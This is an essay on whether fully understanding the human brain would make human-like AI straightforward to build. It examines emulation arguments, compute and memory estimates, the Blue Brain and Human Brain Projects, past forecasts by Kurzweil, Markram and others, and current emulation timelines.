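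Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system based on part of LeCun's design, learned from over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory it had never seen. But engineers trained it with backpropagation and built it from the same type of network as a language model, so its success is weak evidence about whether anyone has understood the cortex.

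Byrnes studies the steering subsystem, hoping to learn which drives would make a brain-like AI care about people. Byrnes isn't trying to build such an AI, and would prefer that nobody work out the learning algorithm until researchers know how to make the resulting AI safe.

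## The argument that full understanding would make human-like AI straightforward

Some people think that if neuroscientists worked out what every part of the human brain does and why, building a human-like AI would be ordinary engineering. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a related argument, in which engineers copy the brain whether or not anyone understands it.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

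Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI.

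Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting people to become able to simulate a brain. First, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no sign of a limit. Second, a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so in principle it could simulate a brain particle by particle.

The point about physics shows that emulation is possible in principle, but not that people will ever manage it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain's individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. By Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. If each operation erased a single bit, the simulation would need about 3 × 10²² watts, more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless engineers learn to compute while erasing almost no bits, they will have to emulate the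 brain at a coarser level, which will work only if the omitted detail is unnecessary.

The third premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and an emulation reproduces at least the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour.

### The stronger claim

In 1980, Jeff Hawkins was an engineer at Intel who believed that "once we understood how brains worked, we could build them", as he and Blakeslee recount in *On Intelligence* (2004). He wrote to Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, proposing a research group that could start with one person, himself. Intel's chief scientist, Ted Hoff, turned him down because he didn't believe anyone would understand the brain in the foreseeable future. Hoff didn't dispute that understanding the brain would lead to building one.

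Terrence Sejnowski made a similar claim thirty years later in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Once physicists understood parts of nature, engineers built aeroplanes and radios. Sejnowski wrote that people who understand brains should likewise be able to build devices with cognitive abilities, such as cars that drive better than we do.

To get from a full understanding of the brain to a human-like AI, someone has to accept five premises:

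1. The brain is a physical machine.
2. A computer can carry out whatever in the brain matters for thought and behaviour.
3. Full understanding would give engineers a specification they could build from.
4. Available hardware could run it.
5. The result would be human-like.

### A machine, and a computer

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, because every other organ seems to be one. Someone could object that a non-physical mind acts on neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that anything outside physics changes what the brain does. Ordinary electricity and chemistry explain the spikes of isolated neurons well, so there is little need for a non-physical cause there.

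The psychologist Gary Marcus says in Nautilus' *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?* that the brain is literally a computer. It takes in information, transforms it, combines it with memories and uses the result to control the body. Marcus is clearly right by that definition, but it is too broad to show that a digital computer could do the same job. A better reason to accept the second premise is that the known arguments for non-computable processes in the brain are weak.

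A full understanding of the brain would include knowing which of its details matter, so nobody has to specify them in advance. This makes the second premise much easier to defend here than in a plan to copy a brain that no one understands.

### From understanding to a specification

Knowing how something works has sometimes led to a working machine within a few years, and sometimes hasn't after several lifetimes.

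| What people understood | What they built |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, in early 1939 | A reactor in 1942 |
| Radio waves, which Maxwell predicted in 1865 | A transmitter and receiver in the late 1880s |
| Fusion in the Sun, in the late 1930s | A bomb in 1952, but no power station by 2000 |
| The heart as a pump, which Harvey described in 1628 | A permanent artificial heart in 1982, with which the patient lived 112 days |

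Fusion engineers got stuck even though physicists understood the Sun. The Sun's gravity compresses its fuel, and no power station could have enough mass to do the same. A copy of the Sun would also be useless as a power station, because even the core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre. Engineers need a much faster reaction, and most designs run at around ten times the temperature of the Sun's core. In December 2022, researchers in California got 3.15 megajoules out of fuel that their lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

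The artificial heart has a similar history. Its designers knew what a heart does, but mechanical parts wear out, and blood clots on artificial surfaces. Surgeons still use total artificial hearts mostly to keep patients alive until a transplant.

In both cases engineers lacked materials or conditions that building a mind may not require. If a computer can carry out everything that matters in a mind, the builder doesn't need a substitute for the Sun's gravity or the lining of a blood vessel, because a computer can run any program that fits in it. The comparison with fusion is therefore a good reason not to assume that construction always follows quickly from understanding, but it is only weak evidence that building a mind would be slow.

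I think the more serious doubt is whether understanding a brain would provide a complete specification. For example, a programmer who had only the explanation of the lobster's stomach rhythm would still have to find settings that produce that rhythm.

People can also specify a system without being able to explain how it works. In 2016 biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they didn't know what 149 of them did. They had found by trial and error which genes the cell needed. They also had to put their synthetic genome into an existing cell, because nobody could make the rest of one.

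Whether full understanding would make human-like AI easy to build depends on what "full understanding" includes. If it includes every rule and number a programmer would need, the claim is true but uninformative, because neuroscientists would already have done the hard part of the engineering. If it means knowing enough to write a good textbook on how the brain works, programmers might still have decades of work left.

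Hawkins was hoping for something more like the textbook, which he and Blakeslee describe as a "small, straightforward book on the brain". That might be enough to build human-like AI if the book contained the brain's learning algorithm and the machine could learn everything else for itself, but not if evolution built more into the brain's wiring than a short book could hold.

### Computing power and memory

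A critic of one of Chalmers's talks wrote in Rationally Speaking (2009) that some machines already had more computing power than a human mind without being remotely intelligent, so computing power couldn't be the problem. Chalmers largely agrees and considers software the bigger bottleneck.

That same year, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project, called it a hoax because its neurons were so simplified. Sejnowski pointed out that the activity in both groups' simulations looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. Full understanding would supply the missing program, but it would not settle whether anyone has a computer that could run it.

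Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models of a whole human brain. The simpler one uses single-point neurons. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The program recalculates everything every 0.1 milliseconds. Their figures for the detailed model are:

| | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 86 billion | 170 trillion |
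| FLOP/s for each | 3.45 million | 80,000 |
| Total FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98% of the work. Giving every neuron 500 compartments instead of five would therefore only about triple the total.

The H100, a chip Nvidia sold in large numbers to AI companies in 2023 and 2024, is a convenient yardstick. The table assumes the model stores 16 bytes per synapse.

| What the model needs | One H100 provides | Chips needed |
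|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| 2.7 petabytes of memory | 80 gigabytes | 34,000 |
| 27 million terabytes read from memory each second | about 3 terabytes | 9 million |

An H100 can do over ten times as many operations a second when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is most of what AI programs do, as it can on other arithmetic. Brain models can't easily use this speedup, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s on block multiplication, but without the speedup it would reach only about half the speed the detailed brain model needs.

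The worst problem is the speed of reading from memory, which is improving slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold.

Programmers could avoid most of the reading by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse then needs one update a second instead of 10,000. Even at 100 operations per update, the synapses would need less than 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and fewer than 5,000 H100s could do all the arithmetic. Holding the model in memory would still take 34,000 H100s, or about 9,400 of Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. In practice the number would be higher, because today's chips and software are inefficient at such scattered updates.

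The detailed model also leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia. Learning alone could double the memory required, since the program would have to track each synapse's recent history. A model that needed finer chemical detail might be infeasible, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason.

In 2024, a team used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than a living brain.

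A large AI company could therefore probably run the detailed model today if it had one. At $2 an hour per chip, the 34,000 H100s would cost $68,000 an hour.

### Why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is about 1/14,000 of what the detailed model needs. A single H100 can reach that speed when multiplying matrices.

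Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating how much computing power would match the brain's. The method he trusts most considers what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to do the brain's tasks, and gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. Another starts from a part of the brain whose function computers can already roughly perform, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.

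A third method uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If it erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it, the computer needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

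The estimates differ mainly because they are for different kinds of program. The detailed model recalculates every synapse 10,000 times a second, even when nothing has happened there. A program that only has to perform the brain's functions might need to compute only the effect of each spike. With 170 trillion synapses, one spike a second at each and six operations per spike, that comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The program might also perform those functions in a completely different way, in which case it could be human-level without being human-like.

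Full understanding should bring the computing power needed for a human-like machine down towards Carlsmith's figure, because engineers would know which details of the brain they could leave out. It would also help them develop the right software, a problem Carlsmith sets aside while noting that such software "may be very hard to create".

Creating the software can take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A machine that learned as people do would also have to go through training equivalent to growing up.

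### A body and a childhood

A faithful copy of an adult's brain would already contain the effects of that adult's upbringing. But even a complete general understanding of human brains wouldn't include any particular person's memories, so engineers who built a mind from it would start with something like a newborn.

Experience greatly affects how a normal human brain develops. In a trial that began in Bucharest in 2001, researchers randomly assigned young children from orphanages to foster families or to continued institutional care. The children who went to families later scored higher on intelligence tests, and those who moved before the age of two generally benefited most.

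Human abilities also depend partly on culture. Marcus observes in Nautilus that nearly all children pick up the language around them without lessons, whereas reading is hard to learn and many societies never had it. A newly built brain would need people to talk to and, to do physics, would need to learn what other people had discovered over several thousand years.

At $68,000 an hour, running the detailed model for 20 years would cost about $12 billion, and researchers would first have to add long-term learning to it. At the speed of the 2024 simulation, those 20 years would take 2,400 years to simulate. Speeding up the simulation is difficult because thousands of chips have to exchange signals after every step. At 100 times normal speed, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about as long as one message takes to cross the cluster's network.

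Human parents can't talk 100 times faster either. AI systems could perhaps do the parenting, but a child raised only by AI systems might not turn out very human-like. Still, developers would have to raise only one, because they could copy it as often as they liked.

The machine would also need a body, real or simulated. Sejnowski expected simulations without senses or movement to resemble at best "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". Researchers disagree about how accurate the body has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that it must closely match the original, because a person's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their limbs, and hormones constantly affect their mood. The opposing view is that a close match is unnecessary, because people who lose limbs or replace a failing inner ear with an implant are still themselves. This dispute is mostly about preserving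 a particular person. A machine that grows up in its own body would learn to use it, so a roughly human body might be enough.

### Ability and consciousness

Even a machine that grew up to talk and act like a person might feel nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. He answers perfectly without understanding the messages or his replies.

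Some of Searle's critics replied that a program could simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. The system would produce the right answers, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. They usually answer that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

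Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives functionalists a better argument. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that send exactly the same signals. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious. There are three possibilities:

- Consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then replacing one neuron, or some tiny part of one, would have to switch it off, which seems very unlikely.
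- Consciousness fades gradually. Then at some point the person would see only in faint greys, say, while sincerely describing bright colours.
- Consciousness stays. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

Searle's supporters can accept that the person's experience would fade. The devices send the same signals as the neurons they replaced, so the person would make the same reports whatever they felt, and those reports are no evidence either way. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. But these patients walk into furniture, and their judgement is often impaired in other ways, whereas the person in Chalmers's example reasons well.

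Another common objection is that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain needn't be conscious. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. Being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts are organised, whereas wetness depends on what the thing is made of. The replacement argument is a reason to think that consciousness also depends only on organisation, but nobody has a test that would settle it.

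For most purposes, an engineer doesn't need to settle whether a machine is conscious, because a machine that learns, wants and reasons as people do is human-like whether or not it feels anything. But someone who wants to build a being with human experiences would also need Chalmers to be right about consciousness.

### Whether understanding has to come first

Hawkins and Blakeslee also write that people could build intelligent machines after understanding the cortex, "but not before". The "not before" part doesn't follow from the claim that understanding would be enough. Someone who understands fermentation can make bread, but people made bread for thousands of years before anyone understood fermentation.

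Sejnowski's example of the aeroplane also suggests that people can build something before they fully understand how it works. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 using their own wind-tunnel measurements, before engineers had a complete theory of how wings produce lift. Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and argues that people should be able to do the same much faster. Developers have since built very capable AI systems without a theory of the brain.

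A more modest claim is that studying the brain helps engineers build human-like AI. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, published by the MIT School of Science in 2018, MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo argued that many different algorithms might explain any one human ability, so engineers who ignore the brain will struggle to find the right one. He thought measurements of real brains could make the search faster and the result safer.

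The neurologist Steven Novella expected understanding and building to advance together. The NESS's *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008) describes how Tomaso Poggio built a computer model of the human visual system to study it, and found that it recognised objects better than earlier programs of its kind. Poggio built this useful model without fully understanding vision, and building it convinced him that he was closer to a full understanding than he had thought.

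## Past predictions and how they turned out

Ray Kurzweil, Henry Markram and others have predicted when scientists would reverse-engineer the brain, and several of the predicted dates have passed. Most of the famous forecasts were far too optimistic, though a few lesser-known ones, mostly about mapping brains, were too cautious.

### Markram's ten years

In 2005 Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project to simulate rodent cortex neuron by neuron on an IBM supercomputer. According to *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), Terrence Sejnowski called the project "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Markram thought this was backwards: "I wanted to model the brain because we didn't understand it." In less than two years the team had simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and Lehrer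 concluded that most of the sceptics had been wrong.

In July 2009 Markram told the TED conference in Oxford that the team would now scale this up to a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain" (transcript of *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*). In the same talk, he gave a deadline: "We can do it within 10 years" (quoted in Orbiter). If it worked, he said, the team would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

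In 2009 Henry Markram, the head of the Blue Brain Project, said that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, but this did not happen. The project had also planned to model a whole rat brain by 2014, but in 2015 it published a model of about 31,000 rat neurons. By 2023 it had a model of 4.2 million neurons and about 13 billion synapses, covering several areas of rat cortex that process touch. That is roughly 2% of the number of neurons in a rat's brain and 0.005% of the number in a human brain. The project closed at the end of 2024.

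The 4.2-million-neuron model has neurons with realistic branches and ion channels, and it reproduces the timing of some of the real cortex's responses to a brief stimulus. But nobody had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the team inferred most of the connections from neuron shapes and statistics.

Critics had doubted for years that making the models bigger would help. Futurism's *Oversold Science* reports that some researchers called the 2015 model a waste of resources. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said she could do her work with hundreds of thousands of model neurons and couldn't see what 70 billion would add. In Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense* (2013), the science writer John Horgan complained that Blue Brain's simulations couldn't see, remember or decide anything, so nobody could tell whether they had captured what matters in a brain.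 The 4.2-million-neuron model is open to the same complaint, because matching the tissue's electrical responses is a real test but a much easier one than matching any of a rat's behavior.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Union chose Markram's much larger Human Brain Project to receive up to €1 billion over ten years. Markram said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky told The New York Times, in a remark that Horgan quotes, "This is a fantasy. Nothing will come close to it in a decade."

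Sompolinsky was right. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, or even a mouse brain. It doesn't take much skill to predict that a huge, unprecedented task won't be finished in ten years, but the European Commission had reviewed the same proposal and funded it.

In the project's first year, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and hundreds more signed later. Some objected to the management, while others, including Peter Dayan of University College London, objected to the goal itself. Mind Matters (2020) quotes Dayan as calling a larger-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature". In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee.

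The project then became mainly a provider of software and data. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article from *Nature*, lists what it produced:

- an atlas of about 200 brain structures, including six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex
- a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses
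- personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery, which a trial with 356 patients was testing
- EBRAINS, an online platform where other scientists can find data and run simulations.

The Human Brain Project cost €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. The official review, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes the whole amount as EU funding, but the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the total includes contributions from partners.

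Pipa and colleagues' review of the Human Brain Project is very positive, partly because of the standard it uses. They describe the project's specific objective as building digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and report that the project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. In *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, the project's scientific director, Katrin Amunts, says that infrastructure was part of the plan from the outset. She is right, but the infrastructure wasn't what made the project famous. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, told *Nature* that the project might not have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

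Several scientists think the Human Brain Project produced good individual results but explained little. Yves Frégnac, one of its members, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, who wasn't involved, complained that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

### Kurzweil's dates and Allen's brake

Kurzweil has made several forecasts about the brain, and people often confuse them. In 2005 he expected effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s, a date that he called "conservative" in an interview quoted by Econlib (2005). For a working artificial brain his date is later. "On that question I've consistently said 2029," he told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*

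Critics sometimes hold Kurzweil to a 2020 deadline because of a 2010 Wired story by Ganapati, *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, so it would be unfair to count 2020 as a failed prediction.

The mid-2020s forecast has failed if "effective" is read at all strictly. Neuroscientists have many models of brain regions, and Kurzweil could already count a couple of dozen in 2005. But neuroscientists still have competing theories of what the layers of the cortex do. Even for the worm, which has only 300 neurons, a model based on the wiring predicts the size of neurons' responses very poorly.

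Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later paid for the Allen Institute's brain research, argued with Mark Greaves in 2011 that Kurzweil's dates were far too early. They thought that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity, Kurzweil's term for an explosive acceleration of technology driven by superhuman AI, was near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument roughly like this:

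1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Detailed understanding is unlikely by 2045, because science advances irregularly and each level of the brain turns out to be more complicated than the last.
4. Duplication is unlikely by then, because a scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
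5. Creating an equivalent from scratch is unlikely too, because AI research is far from the goal and isn't speeding up.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the obstacle in the third step the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more".

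Kurzweil replied within days. He argued that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen claimed, because its design has to fit in the genome and because it repeats the same patterns of wiring. He also denied that software wasn't improving. Computers had become about 43 million times faster at one planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

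Later neuroscience fits the complexity brake fairly well. In 2023 researchers sorted human brain cells by the genes they use and found more than 3,000 types. But the brake seems to apply more to understanding than to measurement, since that study was possible only because the tools for reading genes in single cells had become much faster and cheaper.

Allen's fifth step has held up much less well. AI systems built without a theory of the brain improved greatly over the following 15 years, and in November 2026 one of them, Claude, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI Impacts had noted that Allen gave little evidence for his claims about the speed of progress, and that general remarks about slow progress can't establish what will happen by a particular year.

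Kurzweil also expected software with human-like intelligence by the mid-2020s. So far that forecast looks far better than his forecast about the brain, where Allen has been right. Yet Kurzweil based his software forecast on his brain forecast. In the interview that Econlib quotes, he said that to get the software, "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain."

### Sejnowski and Horgan

Sejnowski had become more hopeful by April 2010, five years after Blue Brain began. In the Scientific American article that compared brains with aeroplanes and radios, he wrote that some people expected reverse-engineering the brain to produce its first results within the decade. He called this astonishing but "increasingly plausible".

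Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that Sejnowski's own examples refuted him. Horgan compared IBM's "cat brain" and Markram's cortex to the model planes that some Melanesian islanders built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right parts in roughly the right places but couldn't fly. He thought the modellers were stuck because they didn't know which details of the brain to include.

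Horgan was right about brains. By 2020 nobody had built one, and modellers were still arguing about which details mattered. However, Sejnowski had forecast useful devices as well as simulations, and his main example was a car that drives better than people do. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars rely heavily on artificial neural networks, but its engineers hadn't worked out how the human brain drives a car.

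Horgan was also too dismissive of AI. He listed the failed predictions of earlier AI pioneers and wrote that there was "no reason to believe them now". Two years later, neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by large margins, and AI progressed rapidly over the next decade.

### A bet over a case of wine

In 1998, at a conference in Bremen, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness. The signature would be a specific pattern of brain activity present when a person experiences something and absent when they don't.

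Koch conceded the bet in New York in June 2023. Some of the evidence came from an experiment in which supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each one predicted. Researchers showed images to 256 people while recording their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as someone saw an image, but they didn't. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Other predictions of both theories did better, so neither was clearly refuted.

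Koch's forecast was more modest than Markram's. He predicted that within 25 years researchers would find which brain activity comes with conscious experience, but not necessarily why it does. He still lost the bet, and then offered to make the same one for 2048.

### Eliasmith's fifty years

Chris Eliasmith leads the Canadian group that built Spaun, a model of 2.5 million spiking neurons that can do eight simple tasks, such as recognising a digit and drawing it with a simulated arm. In 2015, Eliasmith's *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* predicted that artificial minds with human-level intelligence and physical ability would exist in about fifty years, or around 2065. Some of the reasoning behind this forecast can already be checked.

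Eliasmith expected success to come from brain-like methods. He doubted that scaling up backpropagation would be enough, and thought critics were "probably correct" that "mountains of data" wouldn't be enough either. He also expected artificial agents to run mostly on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, because ordinary computers would use too much power. Instead, developers trained today's most capable AI systems with backpropagation on mountains of data, and these systems run on ordinary AI chips. Neuromorphic chips remain mostly a research tool.

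Fifty years now looks much too long for intellectual work but more sensible for physical work. Eliasmith warned that robots' motors and sense of touch were far behind those of animals, and robots still can't match a person's hands. He thought the most fragile part of his forecast was the need to combine many separate abilities in one system.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, told neuroscientists that it was no use asking for things like "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS team published something close to this for a mouse in 2025. They hadn't recorded every neuron in the sample and had proofread only a small share of the axons, so they didn't fully achieve what Crick described, but it is plainly no longer impossible.

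Estimates of the work needed to map a fly's brain were also much too high. Researchers at Janelia once calculated that tracing it by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. Software improved so much that proofreading the map of a female fly's brain published in 2024 took about 33 person-years. Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse brain already looks high too, if Google's newer proofreading software works as well on other images as it did in its first tests.

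The Janelia and Wellcome figures were estimates of what a job would take with particular tools. People who read them as forecasts of when the job would be done were wrong. Both figures also concerned mapping, where engineers can measure their error rate and work on reducing it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how wrong a brain model is.

### Was computing power the wrong thing to count?

One explanation for the misses is that forecasters treated computing power as the bottleneck when the main shortage was data about the brain. Their forecasts about computers were more accurate than their forecasts about brains, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

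| Forecast about computing | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005: supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence | 2010 | One reached his estimate, 10¹⁶ operations a second, in 2011 |
| Dharmendra Modha of IBM, 2010: at least three years until a machine has the 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes of memory needed to simulate a human brain | 2013 or later | The speed arrived in 2013 and the memory by 2020 |
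| Eliasmith, 2015: neuromorphic machines running billions of neurons in real time | 2018–19 | A machine designed for up to a billion reached full size in 2018 |
| Modha, 2009: a real-time simulation of the human brain's basic elements | 2019 | Missed: a 2024 simulation ran about 120 times too slowly |

The only clearly wrong forecast in the table is also the only one about simulating a human brain. Even a real-time simulation would have proved little. Eliasmith mentions that IBM had already simulated up to 500 billion simple neurons, nearly six times as many as a person has, without producing thought.

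Data on the brain grew more slowly than computing power. Eliasmith assumed that computing power would double every 18 months, which multiplies it about 10,000-fold in 20 years. He also cited a 2011 study that found exponential growth in the number of neurons researchers could record at once, but that number had been doubling only about every seven years, which gives a sevenfold increase in 20 years. Optical methods have since raised the number much faster in small animals and near the surface of mouse brains, but not in people.

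But the explanation doesn't fit Kurzweil or Markram very well, because neither ignored data. Kurzweil said in Computerworld's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* that the amount of data about the brain was doubling every year, and that detailed models could follow "rather rapidly" once data on a region came in. Markram planned to collect measurements thousands of laboratories had already made and infer the rest. Both underestimated how hard it would be to turn data into a working model.

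The worm is the clearest case. Its modellers had a wiring diagram for decades and enough computing power to simulate 300 neurons, but they lacked measurements of how each neuron behaves and didn't know how much signalling bypasses the synapses. More data of the right kind would have helped, but someone first had to find out what to measure. A lack of data explains the outcome of Koch's bet even less well, since the researchers agreed on what to measure, measured it, and still didn't get a clear answer.

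The optimistic forecasters all tracked something easy to count, such as operations per second, simulated neurons or scanner resolution, and assumed that understanding would keep pace with it. Forecasters who were cautious about mapping wrongly assumed that tools would stay as slow as they were. The need for funding may have made the optimism worse, because a promise to finish in ten years fits a funding programme, and a scientist who asked for a billion euros to make partial progress over fifty years would probably not have got it.

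## Present forecasts for neuroscience, and what AI could change

Current forecasts about the brain range from a few years to never. Much of the spread comes from people forecasting different things, such as a complete explanation of the brain, a map of a whole human brain or a working copy of one. Most of the forecasts leave out AI, which may do a large part of the research.

### Will anyone understand the brain?

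*Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, collects answers from twelve people the centre calls leading neuroscientists. Seven think nobody will ever understand the brain completely, two doubt that anyone will, and one, Megha Sehgal, doesn't expect it within a lifetime. The other two, Arjun Bharioke and Dileep George, describe what would count as understanding but give no date.

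Most of the seven took complete understanding to mean an account with nothing left to explain, a standard by which nobody completely understands the liver. Peter Dayan, who had opposed the Human Brain Project's goal, puts the chance of such an account at "essentially zero", but points out that physicists haven't finished with particle physics either. Martin Munz expects that people will always be able to ask a more detailed question. Botond Roska thinks researchers may one day know, neuron by neuron, what circuits do, and would then have to start studying every gene and protein.

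Mark Walton gives a different reason. He argues that people have studied human culture for much longer than they have studied neurons without getting close to understanding it, and that brain science may never help explain how a great novel gets written.

Several of the same people are much more hopeful about more limited kinds of understanding. Dayan hopes that in the "medium term" neuroscientists will know enough to help make predictions in psychiatry and design treatments, mostly without knowing the molecular details of each synapse. Ehud Ahissar says that full understanding "will take forever" but expects practical understanding to gradually grow enough to help engineers build robots and to help people with impaired speech or perception.

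Bharioke proposes a testable standard for understanding a group of neurons. Someone who understands the group should be able to predict what a particular neuron will do, given the group's connections and activity. Bharioke says neuroscientists don't yet have general rules for this. The model of the fly's feeding circuits does something similar for one part of a small brain, so by this standard neuroscientists have at least made a start.

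George's standard is the closest to the one a builder would use. It requires a machine that generalises as flexibly as a person, learns from as little data, and matches the circuits of the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus in detail. George finds it hard to predict when it will be met, partly because someone has to keep a good team on the problem for long enough while work on existing AI offers its members quicker rewards.

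These answers are weak evidence about when anyone will know enough to build an artificial mind. They come from only twelve interviews, and the centre asked whether people would ever "truly" understand the brain, which invites the strictest reading of "understand".

### Dates for a copied brain

Emulation forecasts are easier to compare because they include dates. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could exist within three to eight years of 2026, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

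Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to the late 2090s. The human budget still looks low, because it is less than the roughly $100 billion that Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost at today's equipment prices. Modellers would pool data from many brains, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality.

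In May 2026 the Allen Institute also described human emulation as "a few decades away". It was reporting on the study that Schons led and one of the institute's own investigators co-authored, so this is not an independent estimate.

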